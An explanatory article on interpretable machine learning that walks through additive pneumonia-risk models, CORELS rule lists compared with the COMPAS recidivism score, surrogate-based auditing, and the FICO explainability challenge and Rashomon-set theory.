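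The algorithm then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds the best ones. The researchers chose ten pairs based on tests on held-out patients, so the finished model had 56 terms. They trained it on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. A curve is less trustworthy where its 100 versions differ, as they do for patients over 90.

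The table gives the AUC of each model on the pneumonia data and on a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. LogitBoost is another boosting method, but it doesn't have to keep features separate.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
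| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia by a small margin. In 1,000 pairings of a patient who died with one who survived, it would rank about 14 more correctly than logistic regression and about 12 more than the random forest. Most of its advantage over logistic regression came from its finer curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into bands for logistic regression, and when the additive model had to use the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, or about 10 in 1,000 pairings.

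The table doesn't include a neural network. The paper reports that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would make them about as accurate as the additive model. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also describes the two as equally accurate.

### Editing the model

The asthma graph has only two values, and the one for patients with asthma is below zero. The additive model had again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor who notices this can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, leaving the other 55 terms unchanged. The researchers centred every term on zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions up or down overall.

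Other graphs also looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had recognised either problem in the 1990s. The heart rate graph had an odd shape, and the researchers found that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. The database listed the rate as zero whenever it was normal or missing, as it was for 91% of patients.

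The doctor has to use medical knowledge to decide how far to raise the asthma term, because the records include no asthma patients who stayed at home. Raising it would probably lower the model's AUC on the test patients, since those with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A developer who went only by test scores would therefore reject the change.

### Four thousand terms

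The readmission model was far larger, with 4,456 terms and 3,956 features, including test results, drugs and earlier hospital stays. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823 from the following year. Its AUC was almost identical to LogitBoost's.

They examined three patients rather than the whole model, listing the six terms that added most to each one's risk. The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the top four terms were all counts of hospital visits, including 19 inpatient stays in the past year. For the second, also at 93%, all six terms were drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of treating it. The third had a risk of about 9%, close to the average, and none of the terms added much.

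These lists are easy to read but leave out most of the calculation. Raising the risk from the average of 9% to 93% takes nearly five points on the log-odds scale, and the second patient's six listed terms add only about 1.5. The rest comes from lower-ranked terms that the list omits. The researchers acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and say that the number of terms relevant to one patient is often below 100.

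In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. A doctor can get an exact breakdown of any prediction, but checking the whole model for another asthma rule would be a lot of work. At a minute per graph, the pneumonia model takes less than an hour to read and the readmission model takes 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance. Sorting by effect on overall AUC would put a dangerous term for a rare condition near the bottom, so they also propose ranking terms by the most they can add to or subtract from any one patient's score.

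### When features share an effect

Even a short additive model can mislead a careful reader if its features overlap. Suppose every patient with asthma wheezes and nobody else does. A model could subtract 0.4 points from the risk score for asthma and nothing for wheezing. It could also subtract 0.2 for each, or add 0.3 for asthma and subtract 0.7 for wheezing. All three versions make the same predictions, but in the last one the asthma graph looks sensible because it shows asthma raising the risk. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the first version loses the dangerous pattern and the second keeps half of it. The last one gets worse, because patients with asthma now have 0.7 points subtracted instead of 0.4.

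Real features seldom overlap so completely, but some in the pneumonia data overlap partly. One feature counts how many of ten diseases, including asthma, a patient has. Asthma therefore affects the score through at least two graphs, and a doctor who edits one leaves the other unchanged. Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not help either, since the new model could recover some of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

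Adding a feature can also change the graphs, just as it can change the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) discuss adding a feature closely correlated with asthma, and expect the retrained model to show asthma raising the risk. A record of how intensively the hospital treated each patient might have this effect, because the model could then link the patients' survival to their treatment.

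The curves therefore accurately show how the model computes its score, but they show associations, not causes. In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, while 100 or 200 in a year lower it. Many people with that many visits are on dialysis and see hospital staff once or twice a week, so the curve is not evidence that giving other patients 200 appointments would protect them. The pneumonia curve jumps slightly at age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, or might only be noise. Caruana and colleagues say they cannot tell which from the model, though they needed the graph to notice the jump.

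### How additive models compare now

The current version of this method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), available in the free software package InterpretML. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as competitive with random forests and with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. However, the paper relies on a benchmark from the documentation of InterpretML, whose developers have an interest in how their method scores.

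In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison of seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models. After 68,500 training runs on 20 datasets, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for data in tables. This means a readable model doesn't always have to predict worse, but it doesn't establish whether one usually does, or by how much.

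*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers many more datasets, 216 in all, but compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another. EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities, such as a price, though their scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. EBMs also had a slight lead at yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will die, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The benchmark can help someone who has already decided to use a readable model choose one, but it can't show how much accuracy, if any, they lose by not using an opaque one.

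Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, did include both kinds. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or not representing a real prediction task. They rated the models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten times as often as it loses. They set an untuned random forest at 1,000 points. For the other ratings below, they tuned each model and combined several versions of it. The last column converts the rating gap into an expected share of wins.

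| Model | Rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, untuned | 1000 | 16% |
| EBM | 1292 | – |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained network) | 1414 | 67% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 71% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% |

Unlike the others, TabPFNv2 comes pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table without further training. It accepts at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features, so it could not run on every dataset and its rating is not strictly comparable. Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models like this one were the strongest on small datasets.

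So a developer who cares only about accuracy has good reason to try boosted trees or a network before an EBM. But these ratings are based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. On the pneumonia data, the additive model's lead of 0.012 over the random forest would count the same as a lead ten times as large. Both the ratings and the conclusion of Kruschel and colleagues can be right if EBMs lose to boosted trees on most datasets, but usually by a small margin.

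A hospital can train both kinds of model on its own records and measure the difference, as Caruana's team did, instead of relying on averages over other people's data. It would still need to look at the graphs before trusting the result, because using a pattern like the asthma one improves a model's score.

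## Re-arrest predictions: a secret score and a three-rule list

The company that sells the risk score COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so American courts cannot inspect it the way Caruana's team inspected the pneumonia model. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It dates from 1998, and by 2018 the justice system had used it on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether their parents ever went to prison, and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The result is a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

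In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had later faced new charges. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been scored as higher risk. ProPublica also published the data, so anyone could compare COMPAS with a simpler model on the same people.

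### Three rules from Broward County

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether courts needed a secret model at all. The team, which included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. From the Broward records, it produced this one:

If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.

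Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Suppose two defendants, Daniel and Maria, are assessed with the list. Daniel is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule covers men aged 18 to 20, so the list predicts an arrest. Maria is 34 and has three prior offences. The first rule doesn't fit her, she is too old for the second, and the third requires more than three prior offences. She therefore reaches the last line, which predicts no arrest. One more prior offence would change her prediction to an arrest, while Daniel's will change to no arrest when he turns 21 if he still has no prior offences.

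The list treats a teenager with no record as a worse risk than a woman with three prior offences because of his age and sex. Daniel's lawyer can see that and argue about it in court, which would be impossible with a secret score. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend that courts adopt these particular rules. They point out that the rules describe associations, not causes, and do not account for whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one.

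### How the search proves that a list is the best

CORELS gives every possible list a score and looks for the lowest:

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is a penalty for each rule in the list except the final "otherwise" line. The team set it at 0.005 for the Broward data, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people.

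Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. The program started with 13 yes-or-no features, such as being aged 18 to 20, and combined them into about 122 conditions. These can form 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. Older methods, including the 1984 method that Rudin criticised Breiman for relying on, pick whichever question looks best at each step and never reconsider it. They are fast, but nobody can tell how far their result is from the best possible one.

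CORELS builds lists from the top down, using a technique called branch and bound. It relies on the fact that the first matching rule decides. A rule lower down cannot correct a mistake made higher up, because the person has already left the list. The mistakes of the opening rules, plus the penalty for them, are therefore the lowest score that any list with that opening can have:

lower bound = share of cases misclassified by the opening rules + λ × number of opening rules

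Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of cases wrong, so its score is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. CORELS then tries a list that begins "if the defendant is a man, predict an arrest". Of the 7,214 people in the full dataset, 2,878 are men who did not reoffend within two years, according to the counts in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*. This rule alone therefore gets about 39.9% of all cases wrong, and adding the 0.005 penalty for one rule gives a lower bound of 0.404. No later rules can bring the score below 0.350, so CORELS discards every list that begins this way, including more than 200 million with five rules.

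Other bounds rule out more lists. A rule that classifies fewer than 31 people correctly can't reduce errors enough to offset its own penalty, so no optimal list contains one. Lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so the program keeps only the best order, which removes five out of six arrangements of any three conditions. The program also looks for people whose recorded features are identical but whose outcomes differ. If 60 of 100 people with identical features reoffended, any list must get at least 40 of them wrong, and so must a neural network of any size that has only the same features.

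The search ends when no openings are left to extend. By then the program has either scored each possible list or proved that it cannot beat the best one found, so that list is optimal. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Broward data. Proving that a list is optimal can take most of the time. On 29,595 police searches in New York, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about 0.008 seconds and needed 70 seconds to prove that no other list was better. With λ cut to 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the whole search took nearly half an hour.

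The proof covers only lists made from these conditions, with this penalty, on the training data. It does not guarantee that the rules will work on new defendants or that no other type of model would do better, so the team had to test both.

### As accurate as COMPAS, which is not very accurate

Angelino and colleagues divided the 6,907 people with complete records into ten groups. They trained CORELS on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. The ten resulting lists were nearly the same, with small differences in the age bands and sometimes a fourth rule. On average, they predicted correctly for 66.5% of the people in the test group. COMPAS predicted correctly for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. In a test group of 692, that is a difference of three or four people. The differences in accuracy between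 CORELS and eight other standard algorithms, including random forests, were small enough to be due to chance.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found much the same with a linear classifier. Using seven features, it was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A version using only age and number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS. More data and more complicated models did not help. "Every time we kept reaching this accuracy level of about 65 percent," Dressel said in Route Fifty's *Study* (2018).

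All of these models are wrong about a third of the time. Since 46% of the people in Angelino's data reoffended, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right for 54% of them.

*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2018) notes that COMPAS collects many facts about a defendant but uses relatively few of them in the overall risk score, so comparing two features with 137 exaggerates the difference. The other facts can help a probation officer decide whether someone needs drug treatment or help finding work. A list based on age and past offences doesn't identify anything the officer could help someone change. This is a good reason to keep asking the questions, but not to keep the formula for the risk score secret.

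The public Broward data may also contain too little information for a better model to show its advantage. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested this on records from two other states, which included ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The extra factors helped the model rank people by risk more accurately. Yes-or-no accuracy did not show this improvement, because few people in those states had a predicted risk above 50%, so the best guess was nearly always "no". Two features are therefore not always enough, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they rank people. However, the model that benefited was logistic regression, which is readable. On the Broward data, Lin and colleagues' logistic regression was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

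The simple rules do not remove the racial disparity that ProPublica found. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predict reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS list does not include race, and none of the best lists used it even when the team offered it as a feature. But the black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records, with 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants, and under the list's rules both youth and past crimes count towards a prediction of reoffending. Some of this may reflect policing. Dressel and Farid point out that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. With the list, people can at least see that they should be arguing about whether to count age and past offences.

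### Secret, but perhaps not complicated

Rudin says that no standard machine learning algorithm produced COMPAS, although it often appears in articles about the dangers of machine learning. Experts designed it using surveys and their own knowledge, and judging by its documentation, people could follow the formula if the company released it. In Burrell's terms, this is opacity through secrecy, so COMPAS is poor evidence that machine learning models are inherently black boxes.

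The rule list is better evidence on that question, because a machine-learning algorithm did produce it. It matched a random forest trained on the same records, so at least for this problem, the patterns that improve predictions are simple enough for people to follow.

Secrecy also makes a score harder to use properly. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and that judges are supposed to allow for this themselves. Some judges may not know that they need to. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A defendant who knew the formula could check whether the error mattered. Simplicity helps but does not prevent all mistakes. Courts have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors.

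### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, a court should not rely on a post-hoc explanation of a secret or complicated score. If the explanation always matched the score, the court could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the score 90% of the time misdescribes it for one defendant in ten, and a defendant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in his case.

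She also argues that an explanation can match the model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race, and its explanation to a defendant would amount to "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black". For example, a score might mark as high risk everyone with more than three prior offences, in a town where this describes 90 of 100 black defendants and 10 of 100 white ones. A surrogate that marks every black defendant and no white ones would agree with the score in 180 of 200 cases, a fidelity of 90%, even though the score does not use race.

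Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If the score falls steeply between 18 and 25 and then levels off, a straight line will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a linear surrogate could use race to make up some of the difference.

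The first two parts of the argument are weaker than the third. A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary only for someone who can choose which model to use. A journalist or a defence lawyer cannot make a court give up COMPAS, so a perfect copy of its secret formula would be very valuable to them. An imperfect copy can also be useful, because anyone who has both outputs can see where they differ. If COMPAS gives a defendant an 8 and the copy gives him a 4, his lawyer knows to ignore the copy's explanation of his score. People often use approximations when they know how large the error is and can tolerate it.

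But checking that the outputs match does not show that the surrogate's reasons are right. In the imaginary town, the score and the surrogate give the same result for a black defendant with five prior offences, yet the surrogate's reason is false. Someone who could submit made-up cases to the score would find this out quickly by changing only the defendant's race. Outside auditors of COMPAS cannot do that because they have only the scores of real people.

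### Auditing a score from the outside

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) studied how much an auditor can learn in this position. They trained two additive models of the kind used for pneumonia. One was a surrogate, trained to imitate the secret score. The other learned to predict the actual outcome, such as whether the person reoffended. Both used the same people and features, so the researchers could compare the two models' curves directly. If the surrogate's curve for some group is higher than the outcome model's, the score treats that group as riskier than the outcomes suggest.

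They first tested the method on scores whose workings they knew. One score predicted whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for a bulge in the clothing and one for the sight or sound of criminal activity. From 126,457 stops with 40 features each, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

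The second test bears on Rudin's objection. The Chicago police had a score for people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and had said which eight of the 16 features in their published data it used. Race and sex were among the eight it did not use. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16, and its curves for the eight unused features were flat. The model trained on real outcomes did use those eight, so they contained information that a surrogate might have picked up by mistake. So a surrogate does not always confuse race with the features correlated with it, provided that it has the features the score uses.

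The results for COMPAS were much worse. The table shows each surrogate's typical error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the real score. The additive surrogates here include terms for pairs of features.

| Score | Scale | Additive surrogate | Random forest surrogate | Additive error as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0% |
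| Chicago police | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 2–36 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 7% |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 22% |

An error of two points can turn a medium COMPAS score of 6 into a low one of 4. The random forest did no better, so the error did not come from the surrogate's readable form. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

The researchers suspected that ProPublica's data lacked something COMPAS uses, and tested for it. Suppose that COMPAS counts drug use, which the data do not record, and that drug users are arrested more often. The surrogate will then give drug users too low a score, and the outcome model will underestimate their arrests, so the two models will tend to make errors on the same people. The researchers found no clear correlation between the two sets of errors for the weapon and Lending Club scores, and almost none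 for the Chicago score. For COMPAS, the correlation was a little over 0.1, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The test can't identify the missing feature, and it would miss one that affects the score but has no connection with reoffending.

This matters most for the curve for race. The COMPAS surrogate gave black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes justified. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem with ProPublica's straight line by using curves for age, but the curve for race could still reflect a questionnaire answer missing from the data. The surrogate is therefore evidence that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with the same recorded age, sex and criminal history, but not that the formula contains race.

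The first of these findings may give an auditor enough reason to ask the company for an explanation. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race even when auditing a score that omits it, because features correlated with race can bias a score. They also say they cannot tell which of several causes produced a difference between the curves. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would leave little to disagree about. But her objection remains strong when someone tells a defendant that a surrogate's reasons are the reasons for his score.

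Some audits are two steps removed from COMPAS. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) describes training boosted trees to predict which defendants COMPAS would rate as low risk. The trees had an AUC of 0.83, so the copy was far from exact. Because boosted trees are hard to read, the researchers then applied SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its features. SHAP therefore explained the copy of COMPAS, and both the copying and the explanation can introduce errors.

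A company can also choose the surrogate that suits it. Many different rule lists may fit a set of scores about equally well, and researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on this kind of rationalisation, describes a way to make CORELS list them from best to worst. The program finds the best list, searches again with one of that list's conditions removed from the options, and then does the same for each of its other conditions. A company accused of bias could go down the results until it found a list that matched its scores well and looked harmless. A surrogate from an independent auditor therefore deserves more trust than one from the seller, even if both have the same fidelity.

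### Why secret scores persist

Rudin gives a mainly commercial reason why governments still pay for COMPAS even if three rules predict just as well. A company can charge for a licence to use a secret score, but nobody will pay for three rules that fit on an index card. Secrecy also gives the seller a reason to make a score more complicated than it needs to be, since a competitor could work out a very simple formula from its outputs. The company is also unaffected by mistakes, even if a typing error makes a prisoner serve extra years.

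Sellers can reply that defendants would manipulate a published formula. Rudin thinks a score that can be manipulated is badly designed, because improving a good score should mean improving the thing it measures. This argument works for the rule list, because nobody can fake their age and the court wants people to commit fewer crimes. It works less well for a questionnaire, because a defendant who knew how many points he would lose by admitting that his friends take drugs could lie.

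Readable models also take more effort to build. Somebody has to choose meaningful features and solve a harder search problem, and many organisations have no staff who can do it. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. The Public Safety Assessment shows that something like this can work, since the Arnold Foundation, a charity, developed it and its formula is open. (The foundation also helped fund Rudin's paper.)

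Rudin also proposes two possible laws. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Defining "equally well" for the stronger law could be hard, as the Broward results show, because models that tie on yes-or-no accuracy may differ in how well they rank people. Rudin also accepts that applying the stronger law too widely could discourage companies from working on useful problems. The weaker law avoids most of these difficulties, and a program like CORELS can run in a minute to provide the comparison.

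Governments are still working out how to judge such tools. In three hypothetical cases, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies a framework for deciding whether to use an AI tool. But an agency can only assess the systems it knows it has. In June 2026, California officials acknowledged that the state was using six high-risk systems that were AI or something like it, after reporting none a year earlier, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

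## Loan defaults: why simple models often match complex ones

The three-rule list matched more complicated models on records from a single Florida county, so the result could have been peculiar to those records. A 2018 credit risk competition, which Cynthia Rudin entered with a team from Duke University, provided a second comparison. She and her colleagues have since worked on a mathematical explanation for such results.

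FICO supplied the data for the competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymous records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured by their home. Each record had 23 features from a credit bureau. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half had done so, apparently because the records covered people whom lenders already considered risky.

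Accounts of the task differ. When FICO announced the winners, it said that entrants had to create models with high accuracy and explainability. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, which summarises an essay by Rudin and Joanna Radin, says the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked. It adds, "One team did not follow the rules." Most entrants built a black box, but the Duke team submitted a model that people could read directly.

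### Ten small scores

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Duke entry as a two-layer additive risk model. Like the pneumonia model, it has a separate curve for each feature, but each curve consists of a few flat steps. One feature, the external risk estimate, combines several risk markers into a single number, and higher is better. The model starts at −1.094 points. It adds 0.768 if the number is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. An applicant at 33 gets all four additions and scores 1.799 points, while an applicant at 73 gets two and scores 0.269. The training procedure doesn't allow negative additions for this feature, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Lenders need this consistency because a model without it might refuse somebody for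 having a longer credit history.

The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, with one to four features in each. The delinquency subscale covers late payments, for example, and another covers how long the applicant's accounts have been open. Each subscale adds up the points for its own features and turns the total into a probability of default:

subscale risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(baseline + points for its features))

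A second formula combines the ten results:

final risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(baseline + Σ weight × subscale risk))

None of the ten weights is negative, so a higher risk on one subscale can't lower the final risk. In the team's demonstration case, the final risk was 95.2%. Delinquency contributed the most (1.973 points), followed by the age of the accounts (1.947). An online tool let users click on either subscale to see which features the points came from.

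The model has the form of a small neural network with ten hidden units. Each feature feeds only one unit, and each unit estimates the risk of default from one part of the applicant's credit history. The team could therefore train every subscale separately on the real outcomes before fitting the ten final weights. In the little loan network, every feature fed both hidden units, and it was hard to say what unit B stood for.

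The table compares the model with others. Chen and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times.

| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model without subscales | yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | no | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | no | 73.1% | 0.800 |
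| Logistic regression | yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| IBM's rules (first prize) | yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| Random forest | no | 69.7% | 0.757 |

All these models except IBM's rules used the Duke team's staircase steps as their features. With the original 23 features, XGBoost fell to 70.9%, and no neural network did better than 69.9%. One reason may be that the dataset records missing values as −7, −8 or −9, which a model could treat as real quantities. Much of the accuracy therefore came from how the team prepared the data, which helped the opaque models too. The Duke team also ran the rival models itself, and a specialist in neural networks might have achieved higher accuracy with them.

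### The first prize

IBM's winning entry was also readable. It used a short set of rules that predict the outcome if an applicant meets any one of the listed combinations of conditions. Chen and colleagues complain that these rules leave out whole areas of an applicant's history, such as delinquency, and that a yes-or-no answer cannot rank applicants by risk. They cite the low AUC of 0.621 as evidence, but that figure looks too low. For a model that only answers yes or no, the AUC equals the average of its accuracy on people who defaulted and its accuracy on people who didn't. About half the borrowers were in each group, so an accuracy of 71.1% should give an AUC of about 0.71. The complaint about ranking is still fair, since a loan officer often needs to know which of two acceptable applicants is safer.

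The organisers had not announced how they would judge the entries. They tested simulatability by giving the judges partial explanations for four borrowers and asking them to predict each model's output. FICO says the score also reflected how long the judges took. The judges could not use the entrants' interactive tools or check the explanations' fidelity to the models, so an explanation that misdescribed its model could have scored well. FICO then did its own evaluation, ranked the Duke entry first and gave it a separate award.

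Chen and colleagues object that ease of calculation is a poor measure of interpretability. The apartment experiments partly support the organisers, since people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. But a lender checking for mistakes has more time than a judge with four cases, and can look at one subscale at a time.

### How much half a point means

The Duke model was about half a percentage point more accurate than the best opaque models. To see how little this may mean, suppose a model gets 73% of 2,000 test cases right. The standard error is then

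√(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

or about one percentage point. This is roughly how much the measured accuracy would vary from one random group of 2,000 borrowers to another. If a second model had its own group of 2,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. A lead of half a point, which is ten borrowers, would tell us almost nothing.

Testing both models on the same borrowers is better, because an unusually difficult group then affects both. The comparison then depends only on the borrowers whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 20 such borrowers and the first model is right about 15, it leads by ten. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If the models instead differ on 100 borrowers and the first is right about 55, it still leads by ten, but equally good models would produce a split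 at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues used paired tests of this kind on their ten test groups and found their model significantly better than random forests and some of the neural networks. But their training sets overlapped, which tends to make the results of such tests look more certain than they are.

Failing to find a difference in accuracy doesn't prove there is none, and for a lender with a million applications, even half a percentage point amounts to 5,000 decisions. The better evidence from the competition data is that complexity didn't seem to help at all. Neural networks with two, four and eight layers, boosted trees and support vector machines all scored slightly below the readable model.

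### Counting the good models

Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to four levels of questions. L(f) is the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the lowest L(f), and θ is the tolerance. If the best tree gets 27% wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 28% wrong.

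The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class:

Rashomon ratio = number of models in R(F, θ) / number of models in F

If 1,000 of 100,000 models are good enough, the ratio is 1%. For an infinite class, such as all linear models with weights in some range, researchers compare volumes instead of counts.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked when a large set of good models must include a simple one. They start with a class of complex models and a smaller class of simple ones inside it. Their first theorem assumes that at least one simple model has a true error, meaning its error rate on the whole population, within γ of the best complex model's. The lowest training error among the simple models then probably lies in this range:

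best true error − √((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ lowest simple training error ≤ best true error + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

N is the number of simple models, n is the number of training cases, and ε is the chance that the result fails. With 10,000 borrowers, 526 simple models and an ε of 1%, the two square roots are about 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points. If the best complex model misclassifies 26% of all borrowers and γ is one percentage point, the best simple model should misclassify between 23.6% and 28.5% of the training cases.

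The proof relies on a model's training error rarely being far from its true error when there are many cases. The good simple model therefore has a low training error, and the simple model that fits the training data best has one at least as low, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit requires the training errors of all N simple models to be close to their true errors at once, so N appears in the formula.

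This theorem assumes that a good simple model exists. The next theorem uses the Rashomon ratio to show that one is likely to exist if the simple models are treated as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good (a Rashomon ratio of 1%), the chance that none of 526 randomly drawn models is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. At a ratio of 5%, 104 draws are enough to make the chance that small.

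Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random. Real ratios are also far below 1%. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Semenova and others in which even large Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points, made up about 10⁻³⁷% of all the models in the class. At that ratio, the same guarantee would take around 5 × 10³⁹ random draws. The theorem is best read as an illustration of why more good models help, since it cannot guarantee much about a real class of trees.

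Another of their theorems replaces the random sample with two assumptions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its loss, the measure of how badly it fits. The Rashomon set can be pictured as a region packed with balls that don't overlap. Each ball contains a simple model near its centre, so there are at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger region has room for more balls. Because nearby models have similar losses, these simple models are accurate too. A count of mistakes doesn't satisfy the second assumption, since a tiny change in a score can turn an approval into a refusal, so the theorem needs a smoother loss. The theorem also depends heavily on the first assumption, which someone who doubts that simple models can imitate a good network will doubt too.

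The experiments in the same paper are more useful to a lender. On 38 public datasets, the researchers estimated the ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees for each division of the data. They also trained five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests. Where the ratio was large, the five methods tended to perform about equally well. A developer can therefore start by running several standard methods, which is much easier than searching for the best readable model, and expect the search to be worthwhile if the methods perform about equally well. The competition data fit this pattern, with logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network all at about 73%.

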